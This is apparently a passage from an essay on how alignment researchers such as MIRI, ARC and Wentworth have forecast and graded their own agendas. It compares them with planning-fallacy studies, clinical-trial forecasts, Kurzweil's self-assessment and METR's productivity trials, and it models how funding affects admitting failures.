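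Baig and colleagues estimated that other experts would agree with the first researcher on 77% of these pairs. The best AI model they tested, Fable 5, agreed on 60%, and almost all the other models were close to chance. They had to estimate the expert figure by combining scores from different people, because for many pairs no other suitable researcher had scored both proposals. On the 50 pairs where a direct comparison was possible, agreement was 83%. Both expert figures cover easier cases, because the selection removed pairs on which the first researcher was unsure or saw little difference.

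Low agreement doesn't necessarily make each judge useless. Suppose one proposal in every pair really is better, and two judges each pick it with probability q, making their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so:

chance of agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Agreement of 53% would mean that each judge is right about 62% of the time, and that a majority vote of three such judges would be right about 68% of the time. But 53% is too close to 50% to rule out guessing. The judges also came from just two organizations, so they may have shared some mistakes, which would raise agreement without making anyone more accurate.

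In the recorded discussions, 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize, and 21% from different views about importance, tractability and novelty. In 17% of cases, somebody had misread the proposal. A commenter on *TASTE* worked out that the judges had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. More time would probably have prevented some of the misreadings, but it would have done less to resolve the disagreements over facts, which people often can't settle until somebody does the research.

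All the proposals were for experimental work, modeled on projects that one or two people could finish in four months. Nobody carried them out to see which succeeded, so even perfect agreement wouldn't have shown that the experts were right. A foundational agenda is probably harder to judge, because it takes longer, has fewer close comparisons and may not produce an experiment for years. A funder or reviewer who reads one quickly and alone shouldn't be very confident in their judgment of it.

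### Where the grades differ

| Work | Researcher's own grade | Outside grade |
|---|---|---|
| Natural abstractions, late 2022 | Going "Pretty well!" and roughly on schedule | Slowed down or stuck (tailcalled) |
| Natural abstractions, 2022–23 | A satisfying new proof | Proof seemed not to work, and still no major experiment (Chan, Lang and Jenner) |
| ARC's agenda, 2025 | Fastest progress since 2022 | About a 0% chance of the full agenda working (Matolcsi) |
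| Formal theory of heuristic arguments, by 2026 | Unsolved | Unsolved (Manifold, on ARC's word) |
| Developmental interpretability | Basic premises validated | Among the most interesting agendas, but missing a key piece (Kosoy) |
| MIRI's 2017 program | Largely failed | None, because the work was private |

The first row is the clearest comparison because the two grades came about two months apart. tailcalled, who had once been excited about natural abstractions, wrote the market question around October 2022, after seeing no real news for perhaps half a year. That December, Wentworth wrote that theory had moved faster than he expected. Both accounts may be accurate, since Wentworth could see unpublished work. But the critics who examined his mathematics a few months later, with his help, also rated the agenda's progress lower than he did.

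The two assessments of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) used different standards. Eric Neyman, writing for ARC in 2025, compared its pace with its own past, whereas Matolcsi, who had left ARC, considered how far it still was from its goal. An agenda can speed up considerably and still have almost no chance of reaching its goal. Outside assessments can also become outdated. Winer wrote in a 2026 account for ARC that Matolcsi's posts came out before much of what ARC now considers central.

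Critics may also be a biased sample, since someone who agrees with an author about how well an agenda is going has little reason to write a long post about it. Kosoy's favorable review shows that outsiders aren't always harsher. These few cases show only that researchers have tended to judge programs they were still working on more generously than outsiders did.

The researchers have been much less generous about programs they had given up. Soares called MIRI's 2017 program a failure before any outsider was in a position to do so, and Wentworth called his image editor a major mistake without prompting from a critic. Turner dismissed a critic of his work around 2020, but by 2022, when he was ready to move on from that work, he was just as critical of it himself.

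## How well people in other fields forecast and grade their own work

Outsiders have mostly judged ongoing alignment theory more harshly than the theorists have, but the record is too short to show who was right. In other fields, researchers have collected enough forecasts to compare them with what happened. The students, doctors and programmers in these studies were too optimistic about their own work, often by a wide margin. Their forecasts were still somewhat informative, because the projects they expected to take longest usually took longest.

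### Forecasting one's own project

In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honors thesis to predict when they would hand it in. They also asked the students for the date if everything went as well as possible and the date if everything went as badly as possible.

| | Average days from the survey | Students finished by their own date |
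|---|---|---|
| If everything goes well | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| If everything goes badly | 48.6 | 48.7% |
| Actual | 55.5 | |

On average, students took 1.6 times as long to finish their theses as they expected, and a week longer than their worst-case estimate. These averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later, so the real overrun was larger. An allowance like Wentworth's, which extended an estimate of less than 12 months to 18–24 months, would have covered the average student.

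The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy in 1979. People who commit it confidently expect their own project to go to plan even though they know that most similar projects have run late. *Backward planning*, a later paper, reports that researchers have found people underestimate completion times in a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks.

In a second study by Buehler and colleagues, students were on average 74% certain they would finish an academic project by the date they predicted, but only 37% did. They were just as optimistic when they knew the researchers would check their predictions, so they probably weren't trying to impress anyone.

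A third study had students think aloud while they predicted. About 71% of their thoughts were plans for the project, 3% were about things that might go wrong and 1% were about past problems. When asked, most could remember finishing something late. But they blamed temporary, project-specific causes more for their own lateness than for a friend's. Buehler and colleagues give the example of an academic who blames an unfinished weekend's work on a visit from the in-laws and expects to finish everything this weekend because they are away.

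People who predicted when someone else would finish made the opposite mistake and predicted dates that were too late. They paid more attention to the other person's past. Critics of alignment agendas may also be too pessimistic, so a harsher grade isn't necessarily more accurate.

Medical research is a closer comparison, because the forecasters are professionals and a trial can fail scientifically as well as run late. For *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (2022), Benjamin, Hey and colleagues wrote to the lead investigators of 4,443 newly registered trials, and 740 replied. Each gave the probabilities that their own trial would get a statistically significant main result in favor of the treatment, recruit as many patients as planned, and close on time. The table compares their Brier scores with those of a simple rule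 that always predicts the success rate of trials in general.

| Event | Trials scored | Average forecast | How often it happened | Investigators' Brier score | Simple rule's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant main result | 104 | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 | About 0.25 |
| Full recruitment | 281 | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Closing on time | 536 | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 | 0.14 |

On recruitment and timing, the people running the trials scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. The simple rule had an unfair advantage because its rates for recruitment and timing came from trials registered in the same years, so nobody could have known them in advance. But the rule was also too optimistic about timing, at 27%, and it still scored much better than the people running the trials.

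The investigators were better at predicting whether a trial would get its result than whether it would close on time. When one trial got its result and another didn't, the investigator of the successful trial had given the higher probability about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For closing on time, the figure was 55%. All of this comes from the one in six investigators who answered a five-minute survey, and the others may have been more or less realistic.

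Poor forecasts of how many patients a trial will recruit are an old joke in medicine. *Using evidence when planning for trial recruitment*, a study of people who design and run trials, quotes Muench's Third Law, a rule that the number of patients promised should be divided by at least 10. People in the field can still promise too many patients even when they all know about the problem.

Medical researchers look better as a group. *Predicting Harms and Benefits in Translational Trials* cites analyses of randomized cancer trials in which new treatments turned out better than existing ones about as often as they turned out worse, as you would expect if researchers mostly run trials when the answer is unknown. A field can therefore choose its trials sensibly even if each researcher is too confident that their own trial will succeed. Similarly, funding several long shots in alignment theory might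 be wise even if every theorist overrates their own agenda.

### Correcting for past overruns

The usual remedy is reference-class forecasting, a formal version of the outside view. As *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes it, the forecaster collects a sample of similar projects, works out the range of their outcomes, and compares the new project with that range. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, simplified this by comparing the predicted and actual costs of many past projects and using the typical overrun to adjust new estimates.

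Buehler and colleagues asked 123 students to predict when they would finish a computer assignment that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks. One group made the prediction with no preparation. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished similar work. A third group recalled this too, then worked out what finish date it implied for the new assignment and described how they might come to finish on that date.

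Remembering the past made little difference. The first group finished an average of 1.3 days later than predicted, and the second group 1.0 days later. Connecting the past to the new assignment removed the optimism. The third group finished an average of only 0.1 days later than predicted, because its predictions were too late about as often as they were too early. But the typical size of the error was about the same in all three groups, at 1.8, 2.0 and 1.9 days respectively.

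The students said that they usually finished about 1.3 days before a deadline. Predicting this for everyone would have been a cruder correction and made the forecasts worse. It would have been too pessimistic by about 1.4 days for students with a one-week deadline and 3.6 days for those with two weeks. The students were right to expect to finish earlier than they remembered usually doing, but they overestimated how much earlier.

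The thesis study suggests why correcting every estimate by the average error can fail. Most of the students' best estimates were either within 5 or 10 days of the actual date or very far off. The average overrun was about 22 days, so adding 22 days to every estimate would have improved the ones that were far too early but worsened many that were nearly right. The students' worst-case dates were about as inaccurate as their best estimates, off by 23.2 days compared with 22.6.

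The clinical trials give a more favorable result. If you lower every investigator's probability by the group's average overconfidence, the Brier score falls by the square of that amount:

corrected score = original score − (average forecast − actual frequency)²

This gives 0.38 − 0.36², or about 0.25, for recruitment and 0.52 − 0.59², or about 0.17, for closing on time. These are large improvements, though they rely on hindsight about how overconfident the investigators were. But the simple rule scored 0.26 and 0.14 without any input from the investigators. We therefore learn little from their forecasts about recruitment and timing, even after correcting them.

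A correction is therefore most useful to someone who plans across many projects. A funder with 30 grants can expect unbiased errors to roughly cancel out, and will have a much better idea of how many will finish on time. A theorist with one agenda gets a less biased completion date, but it may still be wrong by just as much.

### Grading one's own predictions

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made predictions for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, written in the 1990s. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil 2010), he counted 147 of them and graded 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. That gave him a success rate of 86%.

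Stuart Armstrong, the researcher with the 2019 agenda on human preferences, organized an independent check of Kurzweil's predictions. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) reports that nine volunteers, using a five-point scale, rated 42% of the predictions as true or weakly true and 46% as false or weakly false, and couldn't decide on the rest. A second group of volunteers, recruited through another website, graded more harshly, rating 30% as true or weakly true and 57% as false or weakly false.

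Even if every undecided case went in Kurzweil's favor, the first group's figure would rise only to 54%. The gap has several causes, and Kurzweil's generosity to himself is only one of them:

- Lateness: Kurzweil counted some predictions as essentially correct because they were only a few years away, arguing that he had made predictions for decades and not for single years.
- Wording: He had predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marked this as true because people carried phones in their pockets and wore music players on their sleeves.
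- Counting: Armstrong's volunteers graded 172 predictions from the same book. In yet another count, which IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports, Kurzweil found 108 predictions and put 102 of them in his top two categories, or 94%.

Anyone who grades themselves by the share of correct predictions can improve the score by adding easy ones. For example, Kurzweil predicted in one passage that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, so Kurzweil got credit for predicting conventional local roads.

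The volunteers weren't neutral either. Readers of Armstrong's results suggested that some graders might not know about the latest technology, and that people tend to read a vague prediction less charitably than its author does. The 12-point gap between the two groups shows how much the grades depend on who assigns them. But the two groups' grades were much closer to each other than to Kurzweil's own.

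Armstrong still considered Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster, because many of his predictions were specific and a success rate of even 30% seemed much better than chance, but he thought Kurzweil's self-assessment was very poor. Forecasting and grading are apparently different skills, so a theorist who is good at predicting which ideas will work may still be bad at judging whether they have worked.

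Psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts for about two decades and cataloged the defenses they used when their forecasts were wrong. An expert might say he was almost right, for example because the 1991 coup meant to save the Soviet Union nearly succeeded. He might say the event is still coming and only the timing was off, as Kurzweil did about several predictions that had not come true by their dates. He might say the conditions for his forecast were not met, because the government never adopted the policy he had assumed. Others said their forecast was the right mistake to make, since the opposite error would have been worse.

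Tetlock found that experts who had been wrong relied on these defenses more than experts who had been right, and that those who relied on them changed their minds less. This is suspicious because the same reasoning should also count against correct forecasts. For example, if a coup nearly succeeded, the experts who correctly predicted the Soviet collapse were nearly wrong.

People working on alignment have used several of these defenses. The MIRI employee who called a failed research push the right bet came close to the "right mistake" defense. Hoogland's remark about someone else's backdoor detector resembles the "almost right" defense, although he still recorded the miss. Funding for several Timaeus projects did fall short, so the conditions for those forecasts weren't met.

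A forecaster's defense of a missed prediction can be both self-serving and true. The most useful test is whether the forecaster stated it beforehand. Timaeus had asked for a specific amount of money to do specific projects, so readers knew from the start that the projects depended on funding. Kurzweil's readers couldn't have known that he would count a prediction for 2009 as correct when it came true several years later.

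### Judging one's own output

People can also misjudge work they have just done, even something as simple as how long it took. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial run for METR with 16 programmers. The programmers listed 246 real tasks in large software projects they knew well, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI.

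The programmers expected AI to reduce the time their tasks took by 24%, and after the study they estimated that the reduction had been 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. Forecasts by outside experts were further off, although the experts had a financial incentive to be accurate. Those in economics predicted a 39% reduction, and those in machine learning predicted 38%.

The programmers' time predictions for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without it. They had a reasonable sense of which tasks would take longer, but they were wrong about the effect of AI. One likely reason is that nobody did the same task twice. A programmer who finished a task with AI had to imagine how long it would have taken without AI, whereas randomization let the researchers compare it with real tasks done without AI.

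This was a small trial with a wide margin of error, from 2% to 39% longer. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other settings, since the programmers had worked on their projects for an average of five years and needed little help finding their way around. The tools were also much weaker than today's.

The slowdown finding is probably out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) found that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten of the original programmers and 4% less for 47 new ones, though both results are consistent with no effect. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

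So AI probably did speed up programmers by late 2025, but their impressions of the speedup may still be inaccurate. METR (2026) later surveyed 349 technical workers about the effect of AI on their work. The typical respondent reported producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value and working 3 times as fast. Seven people gave at least two estimates of 10 times the value or more. METR could look at the public output of two of them and was confident that both were overstating the change.

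METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey. They knew about the earlier trial, and METR tentatively thinks this made them more realistic. They may instead have overcorrected, like the people who predicted other students' completion times, or they may do work that AI helps with less. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without measuring their output.

### What transfers to theoretical research

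The people in these studies were students, doctors, programmers and a futurist, none of whom was trying to found a new theory. This difference matters most for reference-class forecasting. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Planning Fallacy*, written years before MIRI's 2017 program, recommends the method, but only for work that is "broadly similar to a reference class of previous projects". A theorist who wants to replace gradient descent has no list of past projects comparable to the thousands of registered trials that a clinical investigator can look up.

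The method still works for the routine parts of a theorist's job, such as writing papers, running experiments and hiring staff. Groups do these tasks repeatedly, so a group's own record can serve as the reference class. Timaeus clearly met one of the ten later deadlines that anyone can now grade, though several depended on money it didn't raise. If Timaeus's successor promises a paper in six months, a funder could reasonably start from that record and ask what has changed. The funder couldn't learn from this whether the underlying mathematics is any good.

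The studies also suggest that insiders and outsiders are useful for different things. Insiders set their estimates too high but had some idea of which projects would go better, at least on scientific results. The Open Philanthropy staff in Prieto's study, who were mostly forecasting other people's work, were better at estimating how often projects succeed than at telling which ones would. A funder might therefore ask a theorist to rank several lines of research and someone else to estimate how often research of that kind succeeds. The ranking should be treated with some caution, because part of the insiders' skill was only knowing that big tasks take longer than small ones.

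A forecast of unlikely success, such as ARC's 10%, is hard to correct using another field's record. The trial investigators on average gave their main result odds of about 1.5 to 1, but the true odds were about 0.76 to 1, or half as high. If the odds implied by ARC's 10% are inflated by the same factor, the right figure is about 5%. If they are inflated as much as the investigators' odds of closing on time, it is about 0.7%. ARC's forecast resembles both of the investigators' forecasts, because the mathematics has to work and ARC has to finish before AI makes its researchers obsolete. Neither number is a reliable estimate of ARC's chances, since people who say 10% may not be overconfident in the same way as people who say 60% or 70%. A reader who knows only that researchers tend to be optimistic can't tell whether to halve ARC's estimate or divide it by 14.

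The Kurzweil comparison probably applies best to alignment theorists. Benjamin and colleagues could grade the investigators because each trial had a public record of its planned size and closing date. Kurzweil decided for himself what counted as a computer in clothing, and a theorist likewise often decides what counts as a paradigm, a validated premise or an explanation. If anything, theorists have more freedom, because any reader could check what people were wearing in 2009, but very few can check whether a definition of abstraction is the right one.

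METR's trial is a reason to be cautious about the feeling of progress, which theorists often use as evidence. The programmers' work was much easier to judge than theoretical research, and they still got the direction of the effect wrong. Soares relied on this feeling in 2019 and Wentworth in 2022, but neither could compare his progress with what a different approach would have produced over the same period. ARC's current goal avoids some of this difficulty because it includes a comparison with random sampling.

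## What funding and public commitment do to candor

Alignment theorists often have something to gain from an optimistic forecast, unlike the students who misjudged their own finishing dates. Many theorists live on grants and donations, and their funders read their forecasts. Some have also defended the same idea in public for years. Either pressure could make a wrong forecast harder to admit. But the field is small and its main funders expect many projects to fail, so a researcher who reports a failure plainly may be easier to trust with the next grant.

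### Forecasts written for donors and recruits

A researcher who privately gives her project a 30% chance might write 60% in a funding appeal, or replace a dated milestone with one so vague that no one could say she missed it. If the project fails, she might say nothing until her funder has renewed the grant, or announce an exciting new goal in the appeal that should have reported the failure. The founders of Timaeus described their six-month test more confidently to donors than to researchers, which is a small sign of such pressure but the clearest in this record.

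The language of medical grant applications has become more enthusiastic. Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022) tracked 139 promotional adjectives, such as "novel" and "critical", in more than 900,000 abstracts of successful applications to the US National Institutes of Health from 1985 to 2020. All but nine became more common. Because they had only successful applications, they couldn't tell whether the adjectives helped applicants win funding. Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science*, compared funded and unfunded applications to three large funders, and found that applications with a higher share of promotional words were up to twice as likely to be funded. The words also tended to reflect how innovative the idea was, so reviewers may be partly right to respond to them.

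Neither study looked at stated probabilities. A direct test would compare the odds researchers give funders with the odds they give colleagues in private, but alignment theorists have published far too few odds for such a comparison.

Recruits can lose more than donors from an inflated forecast, since they give up years of work. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi recalled noticing that nobody had written down many of the key questions ARC was working on, so potential applicants weren't well informed about the agenda. He blamed himself for much of this because he had put off his own write-ups.

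Christiano gave his 10% estimate in a post that also advertised jobs. Recruiting could still have influenced his forecast despite the low figure, because a project's appeal depends on the size of the payoff as well as the odds. A 10% chance of a result worth 1,000 is as attractive as an 80% chance of one worth 125, and outsiders can check the size of a payoff even less easily than the odds. Still, Christiano probably cared about more than attracting applicants, since in the comments on *Returning to ARC* he volunteered one of the main arguments against working on a project like his, that developers could greatly reduce the risk by pushing existing methods much harder than they do now.

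### Why candor might pay

A funder who expects a low chance of success gives researchers less reason to exaggerate. If a result would be worth $1 billion, a $5 million grant is worth making at any chance above 0.5%. A 10% chance is therefore more than enough to justify the grant, although claiming 50% would still help if several projects were competing for the same money.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about its research, then $3.75 million over three years in 2017. It explained in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* that the main reason for the increase was a very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine learning researcher. Open Philanthropy's staff remained skeptical of MIRI's research, but thought the review strengthened the case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to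 be extremely valuable".

Other funders back the person more than the plan. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) includes Evan Hubinger's reasons for giving Wentworth $35,000 to develop tools for testing the natural abstraction hypothesis. Hubinger, a MIRI researcher who helped run the fund that round, found the project very exciting but would have supported it even if he hadn't. He thought researchers who had already done good work should have "a sort of tenure", so they could follow their own ideas even when others didn't share their excitement.

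A researcher with this kind of backing can admit that a plan has failed without losing her income, but nobody has much reason to check the plan. MIRI asked for similar trust in 2025, when an employee said it wanted to try many odd projects, each unlikely to work, "without exhaustive justification of each one".

In a small field, the people who judge grant applications may also know from experience what an honest failure looks like. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists Soares and Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, among the twelve people who evaluated applications that year. The fund recommended about $1.6 million for MIRI. The group of evaluators that included Soares and Bourgon accounted for only $46,000 of that, so the conflict of interest was less serious than the total suggests. The same group accounted for $108,000 of the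 $258,000 recommended for Wentworth. People who have run a theoretical program can probably judge another one better than most outsiders can. But a theorist who expects a rival to evaluate her next application may also hesitate to criticize the rival's work.

### A small model of admitting a miss

Suppose a researcher has missed a forecast and can either admit it or keep quiet. If she cares only about the consequences for herself, she should admit it when:

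loss from admitting < chance of discovery × penalty for hiding

If a researcher would lose 100 units of funding and reputation by admitting a missed forecast, and 300 if she hid it and someone found out, then admitting it leaves her better off on average only if the chance of discovery is above 100/300, or one in three.

A missed forecast is discovered only if the forecast was clear enough for a reader to recognize the miss, outsiders can see the evidence, and somebody checks. Multiplying the chances of these three conditions gives the chance of discovery. The percentages in this table are invented, but they show how quickly that chance can fall.

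| Forecast | Clear enough to judge | Evidence visible | Somebody checks | Chance of discovery | Expected penalty | Does admitting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise, public research | 90% | 90% | 60% | 49% | 146 | Yes |
| Vague, public research | 30% | 90% | 60% | 16% | 49 | No |
| Precise, private research | 90% | 20% | 60% | 11% | 32 | No |
| Vague, private research | 30% | 20% | 60% | 4% | 11 | No |

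If a forecast was either vague or private, a researcher has more to gain by staying silent about its failure than by admitting it, even if they didn't make it vague or private for that reason. MIRI had other reasons for its secrecy, but the secrecy still made failed forecasts just as hard to discover.

Funders' reporting rules also affect candor. In the spring of 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund made some grants anonymously and referred others to private donors who didn't require a public report. It sensibly asked an outside researcher to review one of the anonymous grants. A few months later, as Bergal, Habryka and colleagues noted in *July 2021*, the fund made public reports optional for all grantees. The fund also shows grantees its write-ups before publishing them, as Open Philanthropy did with MIRI's staff for its page on their 2020 grant. These practices protect applicants from embarrassment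 and let them correct errors, but they leave outsiders with less to check and probably make the published judgments gentler.

The loss from admitting a failure can also change. Once a researcher has secured a two-year grant, she might lose 30 instead of 100 by admitting a failure, and admitting it is then the better choice whenever the chance of discovery is above 10%. Stating low odds at the start also reduces the loss, because a failure damages her reputation much less if she gave the project a 10% chance of success than if she gave it 90%.

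The model leaves out conscience, which may be the main reason people admit things. It also assumes that the researcher published a forecast and knows it missed. Someone who never forecasts has no misses to admit, so a community that punishes misses too harshly may end up with fewer forecasts without becoming more candid.

### MIRI's donors before and after the admission

MIRI's December 2020 admission of failure is hard to explain with the model. The research was private and MIRI had published no odds for it, so outsiders had almost no chance of discovering the failure. On these assumptions, the model predicts that MIRI would stay silent unless admitting the failure would do it very little harm. MIRI's funding record suggests that the harm may have been small.

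| Date | Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $500,000 |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy, over three years | $3.75M |
| 2019 | Open Philanthropy, over two years | $2.65M |
| February 2020 | Open Philanthropy, over two years | $7.70M |
| December 2020 (same post as the admission) | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $563,000 |
| May 2021 | Anonymous cryptocurrency investor | $15.59M |
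| May 2021 | Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum | $4.38M |
| December 2025 | Public fundraiser, including matching money | $3.4M |
| Early 2026 | Anonymous donor | $2.9M |
| Early 2026 | Dustin Moskovitz | $10M |

The 2020 grant from Open Philanthropy was the largest MIRI had received. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* (2020) dates the award to February, and MIRI (2020) announced it in April. Together with the rest of the 2019 grant, it provided $4.38 million a year, or about 60% of the budget MIRI expected for 2020 and 2021. MIRI therefore already had most of its funding for the next year when Soares wrote that the program had largely failed.

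Two facts count against the idea that MIRI waited for the grant before admitting problems with the program, though the dates allow it. Soares said publicly in December 2019, two months before the award, that he was disappointed with the program's progress. And in its 2020 update, MIRI linked the change of direction to working arrangements it adopted after March, when many of its researchers moved to the countryside because of the pandemic. They tried out ideas faster there, and turning away from the 2017 program was the biggest change that resulted. This is MIRI's own account, so it can't settle the matter.

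MIRI also did not cover the failure with a new promise. It held no fundraiser that winter and told donors it would wait to make its case until its plans were "more solid". It could wait because it had already received about $6.4 million in 2020, but many organizations with secure funding would have asked for donations anyway.

Five months later, MIRI received two gifts totaling almost $20 million, announced in *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021). Each donor had previously given about $1 million or more, and cryptocurrency prices had risen enormously. Buterin gave 1,050 units of Ethereum's currency, worth about $4,170 each, which would have been worth well under $1 million in total at December 2020 prices. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) notes that donors with cryptocurrency have tended to give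 more in boom years. The gifts therefore don't show that the donors were rewarding candor, only that the admission didn't drive these two supporters away.

The anonymous donor let MIRI spend only $2.5 million of the donation a year until 2025, so MIRI had a steady income for four years whatever its research produced. MIRI was still receiving that income when it announced in January 2024 that policy would probably take priority over research. At the end of that year, it had $16 million in reserve, enough for about two years, but it didn't know how many of the people who had funded its alignment research in 2019 would also pay for policy work.

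When MIRI finally held another fundraiser in December 2025, it raised 57% of its $6 million target. MIRI stated near the top of the appeal that it had moved from technical research to raising the alarm about superintelligence, so donors knew about the change. According to MIRI, returning donors made up fewer than half of the 350 or so contributors but gave 62% of the money. The $10 million from Moskovitz followed early in 2026. He and his wife had supplied most of the money for Open Philanthropy's grants, so the biggest backer of MIRI's earlier research was still willing to support it after the change.

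### Wentworth's grants and the doubts at ARC

Wentworth's early funders didn't require him to publish odds. The Long-Term Future Fund gave him $30,000 in 2019 to build a theory of abstraction, and he received a second grant of $35,000 in April 2021. Four of the six fund managers gave the second application the highest possible score. Eight months later, he published *The Plan*, which gave odds of "better than 50/50".

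In December 2024 he lowered his odds and called the image editor a major mistake. The following year, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $258,000 for research he led and $230,000 for research led by his collaborator Lorell. As with MIRI, candor evidently didn't prevent funding, but we can't tell from the figures whether it helped. The later grants may cover more people or a longer period, and the evaluators may have liked his theorems enough to ignore his forecasts.

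Wentworth's case also shows a drawback of something like tenure. Two years after the 2021 grant, there had still been no major test of the natural abstraction hypothesis. He had turned to theory, which Hubinger had wanted him to feel free to do. A funder who insisted on the test might have got a rushed experiment, or might have learned much earlier how far off a real one was.

The same round of grants included $30,000 for Turner to formalize the problem of avoiding side effects. By the end of 2022, he was calling his own method for that problem pointless for aligning AGI. He had finished his doctorate by then and was moving to other research, so the admission no longer threatened the project he was paid to work on.

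Matolcsi's experience at ARC fits the model more closely, although he feared losing a career rather than a grant. By his own account, he told his colleagues about his doubts from early on and spent most of his time there asking Christiano and Xu the same few basic questions. But he avoided explaining the research to people outside ARC. Eight months after he started, two visiting friends noticed that he changed the subject whenever they asked about his work. He stayed another seven months, mostly because he thought of himself as a mathematician who couldn't code and feared he would find nothing else to do. He published his criticisms only after he left.

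ARC doesn't seem to have caused this silence. Matolcsi described his colleagues as very nice and receptive to his doubts, and ARC supported the posts and recommended them to its readers. One colleague disputed his claim that the agenda fails at the first basic question, arguing that his objections depended on finer details. Matolcsi had also overestimated the downsides of leaving. When he applied for other jobs, he soon had offers from two government bodies, and he later wrote that he enjoyed enforcing regulations more than any research job he had held.

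Unlike some others at ARC, Winer was still working there when he published his blunt account of its research in 2026. But he listed difficulties rather than arguing that the agenda was doomed, and an employee can publish a list of difficulties much more easily than a claim that their employer's main project won't work.

These histories show only the order in which things happened. They cover two organizations and a few individuals, and we know about them because somebody was candid. A theorist who successfully hid a missed forecast, or lost a grant after admitting one, would be much harder to find.

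### Defending a public position

People may also defend a failing plan because they chose it. In an experiment published in 1976, Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play an executive dividing research money between two parts of a company. Half chose which part would get the first $10 million, and the other half learned that someone else had already chosen. Staw then told some students that the chosen part had done well and others that it had done badly, and gave each student another $20 million to divide. Students whose own choice had done badly gave it about $13 million on average. The other three groups gave the chosen part between about $8 million and $9.5 million.

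Later tests have given this result weaker support than its fame suggests. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a database of repeated experiments, lists one replication with mixed results and one that failed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support. Staw's students also had nothing at stake beyond an exercise. A theorist who has worked on one idea under her own name for five years might be far more attached to it, but she also knows much more about why it has gone badly and whether that can be fixed.

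A widely cited 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock is a more useful guide to when public forecasting should help. They concluded that having to justify a judgment reduces bias only under fairly narrow conditions. People think more self-critically when they know in advance that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience cares about accuracy, and cares more about how people reached the judgment than about the outcome. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to move toward it, and those who have already committed themselves tend to look for arguments to defend their position.

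Wentworth's yearly posts meet some of these conditions. His readers know the subject and ask awkward questions, but he had committed to the plan before most of those questions arrived. An appeal to donors meets fewer of them, because the writer can usually tell what donors hope to hear. The review also suggests that funders shouldn't simply punish wrong forecasts, because that would make outcomes the main concern. Asking a theorist to write down why she chose 60% instead of 30%, before she knows the result, would probably improve her next estimate more than punishment would.

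*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the most famous study of failed forecasts, may be the least reliable. It describes a group led by Dorothy Martin, who had predicted that a flood would destroy much of the world in December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter reported that when neither arrived, the group believed more firmly than before and began looking for converts. Psychologists have since cited the book as evidence that people who publicly commit to a belief may hold it more strongly after events refute it.

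Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, argues from newly unsealed archives that the opposite happened: Martin recanted, the group broke up and its members stopped seeking converts. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, Kelly also used newspapers and magazines of the time and traced what became of the members. One reader who discussed the article in *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* suspected Kelly of overselling the discrepancy, but had read neither *When Prophecy Fails* nor the documents. Other scholars still need to examine the archive, but for now the book is poor evidence about how anyone responds to a failed forecast. Soares, Wentworth and Turner all became less confident after their largest misses.

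### Three remedies

If researchers registered their forecasts in advance, a miss would be easier to recognize. If funders hired outside graders, someone with access to the evidence would be more likely to check. If grants paid for negative results, researchers would lose less by admitting a miss. The next table applies these changes to the hardest case in the model, a vague forecast about private research. In the model, a registered forecast is clear enough to judge 90% of the time, an outside grader always checks and can see 90% of the evidence in confidence, and paying for negative results lowers the loss from 100 to 30.

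| Remedy | Chance of discovery | Expected penalty | Loss from admitting | Does admitting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 11 | 100 | No |
| Registered forecast | 11% | 32 | 100 | No |
| Outside grader | 27% | 81 | 100 | No |
| Pay for negative results | 4% | 11 | 30 | No |
| Registered forecast and pay for negative results | 11% | 32 | 30 | Barely |
| Registered forecast and outside grader | 81% | 243 | 100 | Yes |

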